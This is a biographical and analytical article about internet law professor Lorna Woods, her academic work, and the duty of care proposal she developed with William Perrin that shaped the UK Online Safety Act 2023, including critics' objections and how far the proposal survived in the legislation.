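# Lorna Woods: internet law professor and co-author of the duty of care behind the UK Online Safety Act

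## Legal training, academic posts and publications

Lorna Woods is a British lawyer and emeritus professor of internet law at the University of Essex. With William Perrin, a former adviser to Tony Blair, she proposed that social media companies have a statutory duty of care, enforced by a regulator, to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. The University of Essex, in *Tackling online harms*, credits their framework with laying the foundations of the UK's Online Safety Act 2023. The Act imposes duties about illegal content and content harmful to children on search services and on user-to-user services, where users can encounter what other users post or share. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, enforces the Act.

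Carnegie UK, the foundation that backed the proposal, published the first pieces on it in 2018. By then Woods had been publishing on media law for 22 years, and some of the thinking behind the proposal goes back to that earlier work.

### Practice and posts

Woods holds an LLB and an LLM and qualified as a solicitor. She began in a technology, media and telecommunications practice in the City of London, according to the University of Essex's profile, *Prof Lorna Woods*. The best chronology of the following years is an old author note from her EU law textbook, reproduced on a bookseller's page, Wob's *Books by Josephine Steiner*. According to the note, she took her LLM at Edinburgh in 1994 after working as a solicitor, taught European Community law at Sheffield until 2000, and then became Reader in Law at Essex, a rank just below professor. Her published biographies do not name the City firm,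 the university that awarded her LLB or the year she qualified.

The catalogue entry for the 2000 edition of Steiner and Woods's *Textbook on EC law* lists Woods as a reader at Essex. The entry for the ninth edition, under Steiner (2006), lists her as Professor of Law there.

The dates of her time at City University London are less clear. An undated author note, Policing Insight's *Lorna Woods*, describes her as deputy director of research at the Essex law school and "until recently" a director of City's Centre for Law, Justice and Journalism. It also lists the textbook as being in its eleventh edition, which came out in 2012. The twelfth followed in 2014, so she had probably left the City post by then. She most likely left Essex for City some time after 2006 and later returned, but no published date confirms either move, and the two posts may have overlapped.

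By 2018 Woods was signing journal articles as Professor of Internet Law, and by March 2026 Essex was using the title "Emeritus Professor" for her. Essex changed the heading of her profile from "Professor" to "Emeritus Professor", but the biography below it still describes her as the current Professor of Internet Law. The profile gives no retirement date.

That profile is the main source for much of her career, but parts of it are unreliable. Two of the three doctoral theses it lists under her supervision are in clinical psychology (one is about a form of mental health care in the NHS) and are almost certainly database errors. One of the five books listed carries only the name of C. Ferstman, and at least four of the 22 book chapters appear twice. Biographies elsewhere are little help in checking the profile because some of them copy it. The one at Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy,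 CSaP's *Professor Lorna Woods*, is nearly word for word the same. With those corrections, the profile is decent evidence of her posts and output, but it doesn't show whether any minister or civil servant read her work, so evidence of her influence has to come from other records.

### EU law and broadcasting

Lawyers outside the field of internet regulation are most likely to know Woods from a textbook on European Community law. Josephine Steiner founded it, and Woods joined as a contributor with the 1996 edition, according to *Lorna Woods* in the bibliography OBNB. The 2000 edition had three parts: the sources and effect of Community law, the law of the internal market, and remedies. The remedies part covers when a person can enforce a European rule against a government or claim damages for its breach, which Woods also studied in her own research. In 1997 she and Fiona Smith published an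 article on how a claimant proves causation in such damages claims.

Woods no longer writes *Steiner & Woods EU law*, though her name remains in the title. Marios Costa and Steve Peers wrote the fourteenth edition and the latest, the fifteenth (2023).

In *European Broadcasting Law and Policy* (2007), Woods and Jackie Harrison argued that EU law served television viewers badly. EU policy treated viewers as consumers, who can protect their own interests by choosing what to buy. Woods and Harrison argued that viewers are also citizens, and that broadcasting plays a part in citizens' civic life, culture and sense of belonging that a market measure leaves out. They also distinguished active viewers from passive ones. According to the publisher's summary (Cambridge University Press, 2007), the underlying question is whether the law adequately protects "those most in need of protection by regulation".

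They thought the bias had partly constitutional causes. The EU treaties gave the Union no direct power to regulate broadcasting, so it had to legislate under its powers to build a single market, which put economic aims first. Because this legal basis was uncertain, legislators also feared that broadcasters would challenge the rules in court, which pushed them towards rules that suited the industry and non-binding "soft law". Oisín Tobin, reviewing *European Broadcasting Law and Policy*, thought these chapters arguably the best in the book.

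The second half of the book covered specific rules. Under the Television without Frontiers Directive, a broadcaster answered to the regulator of the member state where it was established. Harrison and Woods argued that companies could therefore choose the state with the lightest regulation, and that this set off a "race to the bottom" in standards. They criticised EU merger policy for pursuing two conflicting aims, diverse content and European media companies large enough to compete with American ones. In a chapter on infrastructure, they worried that rules about networks affect which programmes viewers can access at all.

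Reviewers liked the book, with reservations. Peter Humphreys, in *How EU media policy balances between the needs of citizen-viewers* (2010), called it a very valuable contribution but pointed out that several political scientists had already described the EU's economic bias. Tobin warned strongly against any rash departure from the market-based approach, which he credited with the rapid growth of European broadcasting. That is a fair point, since viewers also benefit from more channels, but growth does not resolve the complaint about jurisdiction. A market can grow quickly while its firms settle wherever the rules are weakest.

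In the book, Harrison and Woods treated the means of distribution (networks, ownership, access) as something to regulate separately from the programmes, and they judged a regime by how it served the people least able to look after themselves. Woods later started from similar ideas in her systems-based approach to social media, which regulates how a service is designed and run instead of ruling on individual posts. The similarity is limited, because the book also has whole chapters on content restrictions and programme quotas, and Harrison and Woods found shortcomings in the existing rules without concluding that regulators should leave content alone. The publications on Woods's CV suggest that she moved towards the later approach gradually. They include a 2009 article on "platform regulation in a new age", a 2012 paper on user-generated content and a 2015 chapter on distribution and the definition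 of "media".

### Free expression as a duty on the state

Woods wrote the chapter on Article 11 in both the 2014 and 2021 editions of a standard commentary on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The commentary explains what each article means and how courts have applied it. Article 11 protects the freedom to hold opinions and to receive and impart information, and requires respect for media pluralism. She also wrote the chapter on Article 54, which bars people from using one Charter right to destroy others.

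The right to free expression ordinarily bars the state from censoring, but courts have held that it can also create positive obligations, which require the state to act, for instance by protecting a speaker from other people's violence. The University of London, where Woods has held a research fellowship since October 2015, lists among her interests the effect of these obligations on media and telecommunications regulation. She has worked on one example, the killing of journalists and the impunity of their killers, writing about it with Carmen Draghici in 2011 and 2019 and co-directing a project on it.

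The idea matters for social media because it changes how regulation can be justified. If free expression only restrains the state, every rule for a platform counts as a restriction on speech. But if the state must also secure conditions in which people can speak, a rule that reduces threats and harassment may protect the expression of those whom abuse would otherwise silence. A government could defend a great many restrictions as protecting somebody else's speech, so the argument is sound only if it includes adequate limits.

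Before the duty of care proposal, Woods had also written several commentaries on case law about who is liable for what users post online. In 2015 she wrote about *Delfi v Estonia*, in which the European Court of Human Rights upheld a news site's liability for its readers' comments. European Sources Online's *Archive* lists her 2016 commentary on another judgment about internet comments, and her 2017 commentaries on a Northern Irish case about Facebook's liability for illegal content and on an EU court opinion about responsibility for what happens on Facebook.

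### Surveillance and number plates

Woods has written about state surveillance since at least 1999, when she published an article on the government's review of the interception of communications. Her most developed argument on the subject is in *Automated Number Plate Recognition* (2017), about police cameras that read the plates of passing vehicles. Each time a camera read a plate, the police system in England stored images of the plate and the whole vehicle, along with the time and place, and sent the data to a national centre. A police strategy document suggested a figure of 40 million reads a day. The stated retention period was two years, with plans to extend it to as many as seven, and it applied to every vehicle, including those of no interest to the police.

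Woods first had to show that this interferes with private life at all, since anyone can see a car on a public road. English courts tended to ask whether a person had a "reasonable expectation of privacy", a test she considered problematic and possibly circular. She made two other arguments. The first drew on European human rights cases in which the right to private life applies once the state makes a systematic or permanent record about someone, however ordinary its contents. The second relied on what she called locational privacy, the ability to move about in public without having one's location systematically monitored or recorded. No court had yet ruled directly on locational privacy, but she found support in *Uzun v Germany*, where investigators had tracked a terrorism suspect by GPS for about three months. The court held that the tracking interfered with the suspect's private life but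 was justified.

Woods conceded that an argument based on photography alone would be weak, and that number plate cameras may produce a patchier record than GPS does. She argued that the gaps in the record affect how serious the intrusion is, and that they close as the police install more cameras.

Woods then considered whether the interference was justified. Human rights law requires an interference to have a legal basis, pursue a legitimate aim and be proportionate. Fighting crime was clearly a legitimate aim, but she found very little legal basis. No statute specifically mentioned number plate recognition. Data protection law governed how the police handled the data but did not authorise them to collect it, and the law on covert surveillance was poorly suited to visible roadside cameras. The police had to "have regard" to the government's surveillance camera code, but breaking it was neither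 a civil wrong nor a crime. On proportionality, she relied on *Tele2/Watson*, the December 2016 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice rejected general and indiscriminate retention of communications data. Number plate data was collected just as indiscriminately, and police used it for matters as minor as untaxed cars.

Woods concluded that the regime was "fundamentally defective" and called for legislation with proper safeguards and oversight, as part of a wider review that would cover drones and body-worn cameras. Her argument about legal basis is stronger than her argument about proportionality, because it holds whatever one thinks of bulk collection. The proportionality argument depended more on EU law. She acknowledged that the European Court of Human Rights had been less emphatic about bulk powers, and that after Brexit the EU Charter would affect the UK only indirectly, through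 the conditions for data flows with the EU.

This is already close to how she would later reason about platforms. One sighting of one car does little harm. The harm comes from the density of cameras, how long the data is kept and the analysis that pooling it makes possible, all of which are design choices. Woods objected that the only safeguard before installation was the police's own internal review, with outside enforcement coming afterwards if at all. The duty of care similarly requires social media companies to assess their systems in advance. One large difference is that the danger in 2017 came from the state, whereas the proposal relies on a state regulator for the remedy. A remedy for online harm can itself involve watching what users do. Woods was aware of this tension, and in November 2022 she gave a talk in Ottawa called "Regulating Online Harm and Avoiding Surveillance".

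### Commissioned studies and advisory posts

Woods also had long experience with the question of whether to let an industry regulate itself or regulate it by law. She contributed to a 2006 study of co-regulation in the media by the Hans Bredow Institute, a German media research centre. With seven co-authors, she also wrote a 2008 report of case studies on self- and co-regulation of the internet for the research organisation RAND. (Her Essex biography dates the RAND study to 2007, but the publication list on the same profile gives 2008, the date of the second-phase report.) In self-regulation an industry writes and polices its own rules, while in co-regulation the law sets the aim or provides a backstop and industry works out much of the detail. A statutory duty that companies meet by their own methods, under a regulator's supervision, has a good deal in common with co-regulation. The publication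 list does not show which of the RAND report's ideas were hers.

From 2015 to 2020 Woods sat on the Code Committee of the press regulator IMPRESS, which advises the IMPRESS board on its standards code. Antoniou (2023) explains in *New Standards Code launched by IMPRESS with AI future-focused provisions* that IMPRESS is the only British press regulator to have sought approval from the Press Recognition Panel, a body set up after the phone-hacking scandal. IMPRESS at first adopted the code that its rival IPSO oversees, and produced the first draft of its own, with ten clauses, in August 2016, according to Press Gazette's *Impress publishes draft 10-clause standards code* (2016). Woods was on the committee at the time, but her own contribution to the draft is not on the public record.

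Her part in the oversight of number plate cameras is better documented. Essex dates her membership of the police's national user group to 2015, so she was advising the system's users when she called its legal regime defective. In February 2018 Tony Porter, then the Surveillance Camera Commissioner, announced a new advisory group in *The ANPR Independent Advisory Group is now in being!!* (2018) and promised that it would not be a talking shop. Under later terms of reference from the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, the group offers "challenge, guidance and comment" on privacy and proportionate use but does not approve anything.

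According to official minutes, Woods attended meetings in March 2019, October 2019 and July 2021, and sent apologies in March 2022. The commissioner's office said in a 2025 reply to a freedom of information request, *BSCC-FOI-0625-HD*, that the group had met only once since July 2021, though Woods's Essex profile still lists the number plate work as ongoing. William Perrin, another outside member, attended both 2019 meetings for an organisation called Talk About Local. He and Woods had been publishing together on social media regulation since 2018.

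## The duty of care proposal written with William Perrin

Perrin had spent much of his career regulating companies. In *Technology companies can be regulated like every other thing on earth*, an interview by Samarthya-Howard (2024), he described 15 years in government, from desk officer to private secretary in Downing Street, followed by about ten years running a social enterprise. As a civil servant he helped to create Ofcom and worked on the rules for gas, electricity, gambling and alcohol licensing.

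### How the collaboration began

Woods and Perrin first worked together in 2016, when they helped the MP Anna Turley with a private member's bill on malicious communications over social media. Abuse of women in public life prompted the bill. The duty of care came out of a 2017 meeting where children's charities described what had happened to children online. Perrin recalls a Facebook representative replying that such things happen and that neither the company nor the government could do much about them. Maeve Walsh, a former civil servant then working for a charity, had convened the meeting (Bowie, 2024, *Meet Maeve Walsh*).

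Perrin was furious and took the problem to Woods. According to the University of Essex, they made their first notes on the back of a sandwich packet. Perrin says Woods found the method "in about a week". In January 2018 the two offered Carnegie UK a series of exploratory posts on the government's options. An early one, *Can Society Rein in Social Media?*, said only that a duty of care would "most likely" be at the heart of their model. Woods may well have had the idea within a week, but the pair took several months to commit to it in print.

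The posts began in February 2018. On 24 April Woods gave oral evidence to the House of Lords Communications Committee. Its chair asked for a note on the work, and Woods and Perrin (2018) sent a summary and the first full draft of the proposal. Walsh joined them that autumn. In January, after a year of meetings with companies, charities and officials, Woods and Perrin (2019) revised the scheme in *Internet Harm Reduction*. That April they consolidated the work in a long report, *Online harm reduction*, just before the government published its Online Harms White Paper.

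Both authors worked unpaid at first. Carnegie UK "eventually bought out some of Lorna Woods' time" from Essex, Woods and Perrin (2019) write in *Online harm reduction*. By then Perrin was a trustee of the foundation, a role missing from the biographies on the spring 2018 posts.

Perrin credits Woods with the idea and says his own job was selling it to government, charities and companies. He has no obvious reason to understate his own part, which lends his account some credibility, though he was speaking seven years later about a colleague he admires. The papers of 2018 and early 2019 appeared under both names, and nothing published shows who wrote which paragraphs.

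### What they proposed

Woods and Perrin compared a social network to a place, such as an office, a bar or a theme park, whose operator decides how it is laid out and run. They rejected the usual question of whether a network is a publisher, answerable for what it prints, or a neutral carrier. Either answer leads to arguments about individual posts, and there are far too many posts to argue over each one. They drew on the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who argued that software shapes conduct online much as architecture does offline. Because a company chooses its software, its terms of service and how many people it employs to enforce them, they argued, it should answer for the reasonably foreseeable risks of those choices.

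Their draft duty required an operator to ensure, "so far as is reasonably practicable", that its users were free from harm arising from the service's operation or use. It also required the operator to run its business so that people who did not use the service were not "appreciably harmed" by it. This second requirement would cover, for example, a woman whose former partner posts intimate pictures of her on a site she has never joined.

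The wording of the proposed duty comes from the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, under which employers owe a fuller duty to their staff than to outsiders. "Reasonably practicable" is a weaker standard than "possible", so a company could leave out a precaution if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. A risk is reasonably foreseeable if the harm has happened before in similar circumstances, or if a careful assessment would have revealed it. Woods and Perrin also kept the 1974 Act's rule that an employer is not in breach for failing to guard against an unknown danger.

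Their other model was the Occupiers' Liability Act 1957, which requires whoever controls premises to take reasonable care that visitors will be reasonably safe there. That Act fits their comparison of social media to a public place, but an injured visitor has to sue. Woods and Perrin thought few users could afford to sue a global company, so they preferred the model of the 1974 Act, under which a regulator enforces the duty. Their proposal gave individuals no right to sue for a breach, but they suggested that approved organisations might bring "super-complaints" about systemic failings.

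The duty of care would apply to services with a strong element of two-way or group communication that show users' posts publicly or to a large audience. It would not cover the press and broadcasters, which have their own rules. The 2018 version also exempted any service with fewer than about a million UK users. Woods and Perrin dropped that threshold in January 2019, after people they consulted told them that terrible harm to children could occur on small networks. They pointed out that even the smallest sandwich shop has to follow food hygiene rules. They also added messaging services that allow large or public groups, kept one-to-one messages out, and did not decide whether to include search engines.

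Under the proposal, Parliament would set out the main kinds of harm and the regulator would supply the detail. The list included threats, hate crime, fraud, terrorism, emotional harm, harm to young people, and harm to justice and democracy. It was not exhaustive and went beyond crime. On emotional harm, Woods and Perrin deliberately went further than the common law, which generally compensates mental injury only when it amounts to a recognised psychiatric illness. They wanted companies to act earlier, for instance when a crowd of users turns on one person.

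Woods and Perrin accepted that research had mostly found correlations between social media use and harm, not causes. Companies change their software constantly, and outsiders cannot see enough of it to run long trials. Woods and Perrin therefore relied on a version of the precautionary principle that a British government group on risk assessment published in 2002. It allows a government to act on the evidence it has when there is good reason to believe that harm may occur and science cannot settle the matter in time. The risky activity continues under controls, and Woods and Perrin recommended this approach to companies as protection against politicians who might otherwise ban things in a panic.

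Day to day, the regime would run as a cycle:

1. The regulator consults on a template for measuring harm, and each company uses it to measure harm on its own service and publishes the result as a baseline.
2. The company publishes a plan to reduce that harm, takes comments from users, victims and charities, and carries the plan out.
3. The company measures again. If harm has stayed level or risen, it must produce a new plan, and the regulator may conclude that it has breached the duty.

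Companies would measure by statistical sampling, without watching everything users do. The regulator would concentrate on high-risk services and have little to do with the rest.

Woods and Perrin wanted Ofcom as the regulator because a new body would take years to set up, as Ofcom itself had, taking three years from proposal to opening. Ofcom would be able to demand information, issue enforcement notices and fine a company up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher. They were wary of prison for directors, and even more wary of blocking a whole service, which would also silence its innocent users. They guessed that six sections of legislation, with about thirty clauses, might be enough.

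### A worked example

Suppose a 14-year-old girl watches a video about self-harm to the end. The recommender system, which picks what she sees next, records this as interest and shows her another, then ten more. Some encourage self-harm, while in others adults describe how they recovered.

Under a takedown rule, a moderator checks a video only after somebody reports it, and removes it if it breaks the law or the company's terms. The recovery videos rightly stay up, and so do many bleak ones that break no rule. The company can handle every report correctly and still fill the girl's feed with the same kind of material all night, because nobody has examined the software that selects it.

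Under the duty of care, the company's work starts before she opens the app. It knows that teenagers use the service and that its software repeats whatever holds their attention, so a run of self-harm videos is a foreseeable risk. It might check ages, turn off autoplay for children, limit how often the software repeats a distressing theme, or offer support when someone searches for such a theme. It would then sample young users' feeds to see whether such runs had become rarer. If they had not, Ofcom could ask what else the company had tried. Adults could still post about recovery and find each other's posts.

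Only the second approach deals with the cause, but it still requires some judgement of content. To limit self-harm videos in a child's feed, the software has to recognise them, and it will sometimes mistake a recovery story for encouragement. The speaker then loses some of her audience, whereas under a takedown rule her post could be removed.

### Is speech a hazard?

Graham Smith, a lawyer who writes the Cyberleagle blog on internet law, challenged the comparison with physical places in *Take care with that social media duty of care* (Smith, 2018). He pointed out that an occupier's duty concerns personal injury and damage to property. A theme park has to maintain its rides, but it has no duty to check what visitors say to each other.

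Courts have sometimes held an occupier responsible for what one visitor does to another, and Smith reviewed the cases. Reading Football Club was liable when visiting fans broke lumps of concrete off its dilapidated terraces and threw them, injuring a policeman. Fans had done the same less than four months earlier, and the club had done nothing about it. A members' club was not liable when one guest stabbed two others, because it had no warning. Both cases involved physical violence and a specific danger. Smith wrote that treating the effects of users' words as a cost that the platform generates is something like equating the sparks from a locomotive with the passengers' conversation. He accepted that grooming, harassment and intimidation are different, because in those cases words are the means of doing something.

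Woods and Perrin agreed that existing law would not extend to most online harm, which was why they wanted a statute. Smith replied that they had assumed a duty of care was suitable for such harms, which was what they had to prove. Harbinja and Leiser (2022) later criticised the bill that became the Act, arguing more broadly that risk-based regulation and duties of care are not appropriate for policing expression.

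Woods answered the free expression objections at length in December 2019, in Carnegie UK Trust's *The Carnegie Statutory Duty of Care and Fundamental Freedoms*. She divided online communication into four stages: people create content, the service disseminates it, other users engage with it, and the service sometimes deletes it. Most of the changes she had in mind come before deletion and don't depend on anyone's point of view. For example, users can still copy and paste if a service removes its repost button, and can still post an insult after the service asks whether they really mean to. On recommender systems, she wrote that "freedom of speech does not equate to the right to maximum reach".

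This answer works well for part of the 2019 list but less well for the rest. A system that pushes video after video at a child is the company's own, and is much closer to the locomotive's sparks than to the passengers' talk. But when one user insults another directly and no algorithm is involved, the company has supplied little more than the place where it happens. For such cases Woods fell back on the right to private life, which covers psychological integrity and can oblige a state to protect people from each other. The duty of care is mostly about groups, however, and she conceded that the case law might support such an obligation only towards specific individuals, not towards an at-risk group in general.

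### Is "harm" too vague?

The Open Rights Group's *Online Harms Regulation Threatens Free Speech* called the duty of care vague and undefined. In a later report on the White Paper, the Open Rights Group (2020), which campaigns on digital rights, complained that the government had listed harms in general terms without any means of defining them. The danger, according to SCL's *Online Harms Deconstructed*, is that a vague rule inevitably leads to arbitrary enforcement, which no amount of transparency or appeal can cure. (SCL is a society for technology lawyers.)

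This dispute involves two meanings of "foreseeable". For Woods and Perrin, a company must be able to foresee the harm. Smith's concern is that people must be able to foresee what the law requires of them, a basic condition of the rule of law and of any lawful restriction on speech under the European Convention on Human Rights. A company may foresee that some posts will upset some readers without knowing which posts the regulator expects it to deal with.

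Of the four objections, this one holds up best, though Woods gave it much less space than the others. She acknowledged that laws restricting particular categories of speech should be clear about what they cover, and said that in practice they are often broad or vague. The fuller answer is in the April 2019 report. Parliament told Ofcom in 2003 to protect television and radio audiences from "offensive and harmful material", and Ofcom turned that into workable rules. The precedent shows that a regulator can make a vague term workable. It is less help with social media, because a broadcaster chooses its programmes and employs people to check them against the code, while a member of the public posting a joke does neither. Woods and Perrin themselves thought broadcasting's attention to individual items would be hard to scale.

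### Would companies remove lawful speech?

Jim Killock, the Open Rights Group's executive director, predicted that companies "will always remove more than they need, rather than less". Smith had a similar worry about any duty to prevent distress, and illustrated it with *Rhodes v OPO*, a Supreme Court case about a claim that a father's memoir of the abuse he had suffered would cause his child psychological harm. The Court of Appeal stopped him publishing the full text, but the Supreme Court let the book appear, citing the public's interest in reading it as well as his in writing it. Smith argued that if a platform takes down a post like that and the writer doesn't appeal, potential readers lose the chance to read it and have no means of complaining.

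Woods replied that takedown would be a last resort, except for material such as child abuse images. The regulator would check that a company handled complaints fairly but would not decide any of them itself, and appeals should in principle be open to all sides. She considered filters that screen posts before publication a more serious intrusion than later removal, and cited a UN expert's warning that algorithms cannot detect irony or judge cultural context. She partly agreed with the critics about the White Paper, writing in *The Statutory Duty of Care and Fundamental Freedoms* (2019) that the government's version seemed to lean too heavily towards notice and takedown.

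A company could therefore meet the duty without deleting much lawful speech, but it might not choose to. Woods left the choice of method to companies, and a firm facing a fine of 4 per cent of turnover may find deletion cheaper than rebuilding its recommender. The cycle in the 2019 report also encourages deletion, because its main measure is the amount of harmful material and features on a service, which deletion reduces. Companies would report on complaints, but the cycle includes no equally careful count of the lawful posts they remove.

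Human rights law binds the state, and Woods acknowledged that the state is less clearly responsible for the result when companies choose their own methods. That helps her show that the duty is compatible with the Convention, but it also means that a user who loses a lawful post to an over-cautious company may have no human rights claim against anyone.

### Small forums

Woods and Perrin expected the duty to affect small services only lightly. A start-up could concentrate on its most obvious risks, the regulator would publish simple guidance, and developers could share tested code for common problems. In the December 2019 paper, Woods said little about small services beyond noting that a provider's size is one factor in whether a measure is justified.

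Smith (2026), in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, quotes the government's impact assessment, which estimated that the legislation would cover about 25,000 UK providers, 80 per cent of them businesses with fewer than ten employees. The legislation also covers volunteer-run forums. Smith argues that rules written with algorithmic social media in mind are unlikely to suit what may be the great majority of the services they govern. Proportionality limits what a small forum has to do, but the volunteer who runs it must first work out what that is, without the lawyers a large company has. Some of this follows from the decision in January 2019 to drop the million-user threshold. There was good reason to drop it, since a small site can be very dangerous to a child, but a threshold based on risk might have covered such sites and exempted low-risk ones such as gardening forums.

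Smith published that post on 9 November 2026, eight years after his first critique, and he is no less critical. He says the Act rests on "defectively designed foundations" and doubts that a list of amendments can repair it. He expects Parliament to alternate between leaving Ofcom flexibility and prescribing the details itself. He now argues that users as well as companies need legal certainty, because a platform carrying out its duties may restrict what users can say. He notes that many supporters of the Act are also unhappy, but because they find it too slow and too cautious.

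Smith is writing about the Act, which is far longer than the thirty clauses Woods and Perrin had in mind, so they are not responsible for every fault he finds. But his explanation for the delay also applies to their design. He argues that giving a regulator wide discretion over speech inevitably requires consultations, codes and other safeguards, which take years. If he is right, the short, general duty they proposed in 2019 would soon have had to become longer.

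## How far the proposal became the Online Safety Act

Woods and Perrin had guessed that about thirty clauses might be enough for the legislation. By September 2023 the government's Bill ran to around 300 pages, as Bernard noted in *UK Online Safety Bill Enters Final Stages* (2023), and it omitted the single general duty they had proposed. Woods can fairly claim to have supplied the main idea of the government's 2019 policy. Calling her a co-architect of the Act needs more qualification, because ministers and Parliament rebuilt the scheme over the next four years and she opposed several of the changes.

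The government decided to legislate before the proposal was made, but it still had to choose a method. Lord Parkinson, the minister who steered the Bill through the Lords, dated the decision to the 2017 manifesto, when he said people thought regulating the internet "a crazy idea". His speech is in *Online Safety Bill Debate* (2023) on Parallel Parliament, a website that reproduces Hansard, the official record of debates.

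### The White Paper

The government's *Online Harms White Paper*, published on 8 April 2019, promised a statutory duty of care, enforced by a regulator, under which companies would take "reasonable steps to keep their users safe". This was close to what Woods and Perrin had proposed, but by then many others had recommended a duty of care too. Carnegie UK Trust's *Trust Welcomes Online Harms White Paper* (2019) lists two parliamentary committees, the UK's Chief Medical Officers, the Children's Commissioner, the Labour Party, the children's charity NSPCC and the 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online. All of them did so after Woods and Perrin's posts of spring 2018, and each wanted a slightly different version. The idea could therefore have reached ministers by several routes, though the order of events suggests that most of them began with those posts.

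Woods welcomed the White Paper in the *Daily Telegraph*, which had been campaigning for a duty of care. She wrote that it would make companies "fix the plumbing, not just mop-up after a leak", according to the University of Essex's *Social media reforms receive conditional welcome from our internet law expert* (2019). She regretted that the White Paper left out misogyny and online fraud.

That June, Woods, Perrin and Walsh (2019) made a fuller criticism in *The Online Harms White Paper*, arguing that the government had adopted the duty without clearly adopting the reason for it. In their scheme, a company is responsible because its design choices affect what people post and see. The government's White Paper did not spell this out, so companies could not tell what kind of steps the duty required. Most of the detail was in proposed codes of practice for 11 types of content, each with its own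 list of actions, and the lists leaned towards notice and takedown. A company would have to classify a post before it knew which code applied.

Woods and colleagues wanted codes about processes that would apply to every kind of harm. They compared this to an employer who fixes a floorboard that is sticking up without asking whether somebody will break a leg or only twist an ankle. They also objected to the Home Secretary drafting any code about speech, and warned that free speech campaigners now had legitimate grounds to call the regime one of censorship and takedown.

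Woods also wrote "The Duty of Care in the Online Harms White Paper" for the *Journal of Media Law* that year. The Online Safety Act Network, a civil society network that Walsh directs and Woods advises, cites the article in its *Response to the Australian Government's Statutory Review of the Online Safety Act*. The network uses it to support the point that how information flows across a service depends partly on the company's governance and business model, which a list of content types would miss.

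### Two bills that did not pass

In December 2019 Woods and Perrin published their own bill. Carnegie UK Trust's *Draft Online Harms Bill* set out a duty of care, made Ofcom the regulator and reduced the Home Secretary's role in the codes to being consulted. The NSPCC and 5Rights were among those that endorsed it. The draft shows in legal form what Woods and Perrin would have enacted, and it came more than a year before the government produced a text.

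Lord McNally, a Liberal Democrat peer, introduced a shorter bill on 14 January 2020 with the help of the authors and Carnegie UK. It was a "paving bill", meant to make Ofcom prepare for its new role before the main legislation. It was still waiting for a second reading that October, according to the University of Essex's *Internet safety expert recognised with OBE* (2020). McNally withdrew it after the government published its own draft.

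Woods and Perrin both became OBEs, Officers of the Order of the British Empire, in the 2020 Birthday Honours. Her citation in the official list of 10 October, The Gazette's *Order of the British Empire* (2020), is "For services to Internet Safety Policy". His, in The Gazette's entry for him, is "For services to Technology and Internet Safety Policy". The honours officially recognised their policy work, but they came seven months before the draft Bill and are not evidence of what it contained.

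### The government's Bill

The draft Online Safety Bill appeared in May 2021. The Carnegie team liked its reliance on risk assessment, but Carnegie UK Trust's *Is the regime systemic?* said the draft had no overarching duty of care and called on the government to restore one. The draft also called for "proportionate" steps from companies, where the White Paper had called for "reasonable" ones, and did not make clear what the steps should be proportionate to.

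The team's main worry was that a company's duties started only once content crossed a defined threshold of harm. They gave the example of a Twitter user who criticised Yorkshire Tea. People retweeted the brand's popular reply with the user's name attached, and for a while messages flooded the user's account. Almost none of the tweets in such a pile-on need be harmful enough to meet the threshold. The harm comes from their number, which depends on how the service handles reposts and tags.

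A Joint Committee of both Houses, chaired by the Conservative MP Damian Collins, then examined the draft. Carnegie UK gave evidence, and in November 2021 it published a marked-up version of the whole Bill with a note explaining each significant change, as its *Tackling Online Harm and the Online Safety Bill* records. The committee reported that December and wanted the Bill to open with a set of objectives. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat member of the committee, later told the Lords that this was because the White Paper's duty of care had gone.

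In its *Submission to OSB Committee*, Carnegie UK later told the Commons committee on the Bill that the government had addressed many of its recommendations, though these did not include the general duty. At the Commons second reading on 19 April 2022, Labour's Lucy Powell complained that ministers had chosen a "content-driven" approach over the systems-based one the Joint Committee recommended (Parallel Parliament, *Online Safety Bill*, 2022).

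Late in 2022 the government removed the duties concerning lawful content harmful to adults. The Lords considered the Bill from January to September 2023 and restored some of its focus on design. On 6 July they debated a government amendment that added an opening statement of purpose. Four days later, according to Church in Parliament's *Online Safety Bill* (2023), they debated amendments from Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding stating that harm can arise from a service's design and functions as well as from content. Woods makes the same argument, but Kidron, who founded 5Rights and sat on the Joint Committee, led the push for it in the Lords and had been working on children's safety online long before the Bill.

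The University of Essex credits Woods with influence on three other changes: guidance from Ofcom about women and girls, extra obligations for some small but risky services, and the independence of Ofcom. Each credit is plausible, though the debates show that other people did much of the work and that the results were partial:

- Carnegie UK and a group of charities had drafted a full code of practice on violence against women and girls. Parliament required only guidance, and a service has no duty to follow guidance.
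- Baroness Morgan championed the amendment on small services, which the Lords passed on a vote just before the 2023 summer recess.
- The Secretary of State kept a power to direct Ofcom over its codes. Baroness Stowell's pressure made the directions more transparent, as Parallel Parliament (2023) shows, but the power survived.

The King gave the Bill Royal Assent on 26 October 2023.

### Who says Woods was influential

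The strongest testimony comes from Sir Jeremy Wright, who was Secretary of State when his department produced the White Paper. On 3 November 2026 he told the Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the government had faced a choice between a list of dos and don'ts and a duty-of-care model. Woods and Perrin "persuaded me at the time that the duty-of-care approach was right", he said, in the uncorrected transcript of *The Online Safety Act* (2026). He had come to think that a list of rules goes out of date almost as soon as it is written.

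Wright is a better witness on this point than anyone at Carnegie UK or Essex, because he was the person who had to be persuaded and he was crediting others. But he was speaking seven years later, with Woods on the same panel, and he admitted to "a sense of parental responsibility for this Act". Woods also acknowledged some bias. The other two witnesses were Kidron and Collins, who had also briefly been the minister for the Bill. Lord McNally, whose paving bill Carnegie UK had supported, sat on the committee hearing them. They had all played a part in the story they were discussing, so none of them had much reason to question it.

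Wright's evidence is also limited because he left the government in 2019. It establishes how the duty of care got into the White Paper, but not why his successors kept some parts and dropped others. *It's (nearly) here* (Woods, Perrin and Walsh, 2023) counts eight Secretaries of State over the six years from the Green Paper, the 2017 consultation document, to the final text.

Clement-Jones is the best witness for the later stages. At the Bill's third reading in the Lords on 6 September 2023, he paid tribute to Perrin, Walsh and Woods "for being by our side throughout the creation of this Bill". He was, however, an ally who had cited Carnegie UK's views in debate. Parkinson, who moved the motion to pass the Bill that day, thanked Kidron, several officials and the parliamentary drafters by name but did not mention Carnegie UK. Ministers usually thank colleagues and staff at this stage, so the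 omission is weak evidence against Woods's influence.

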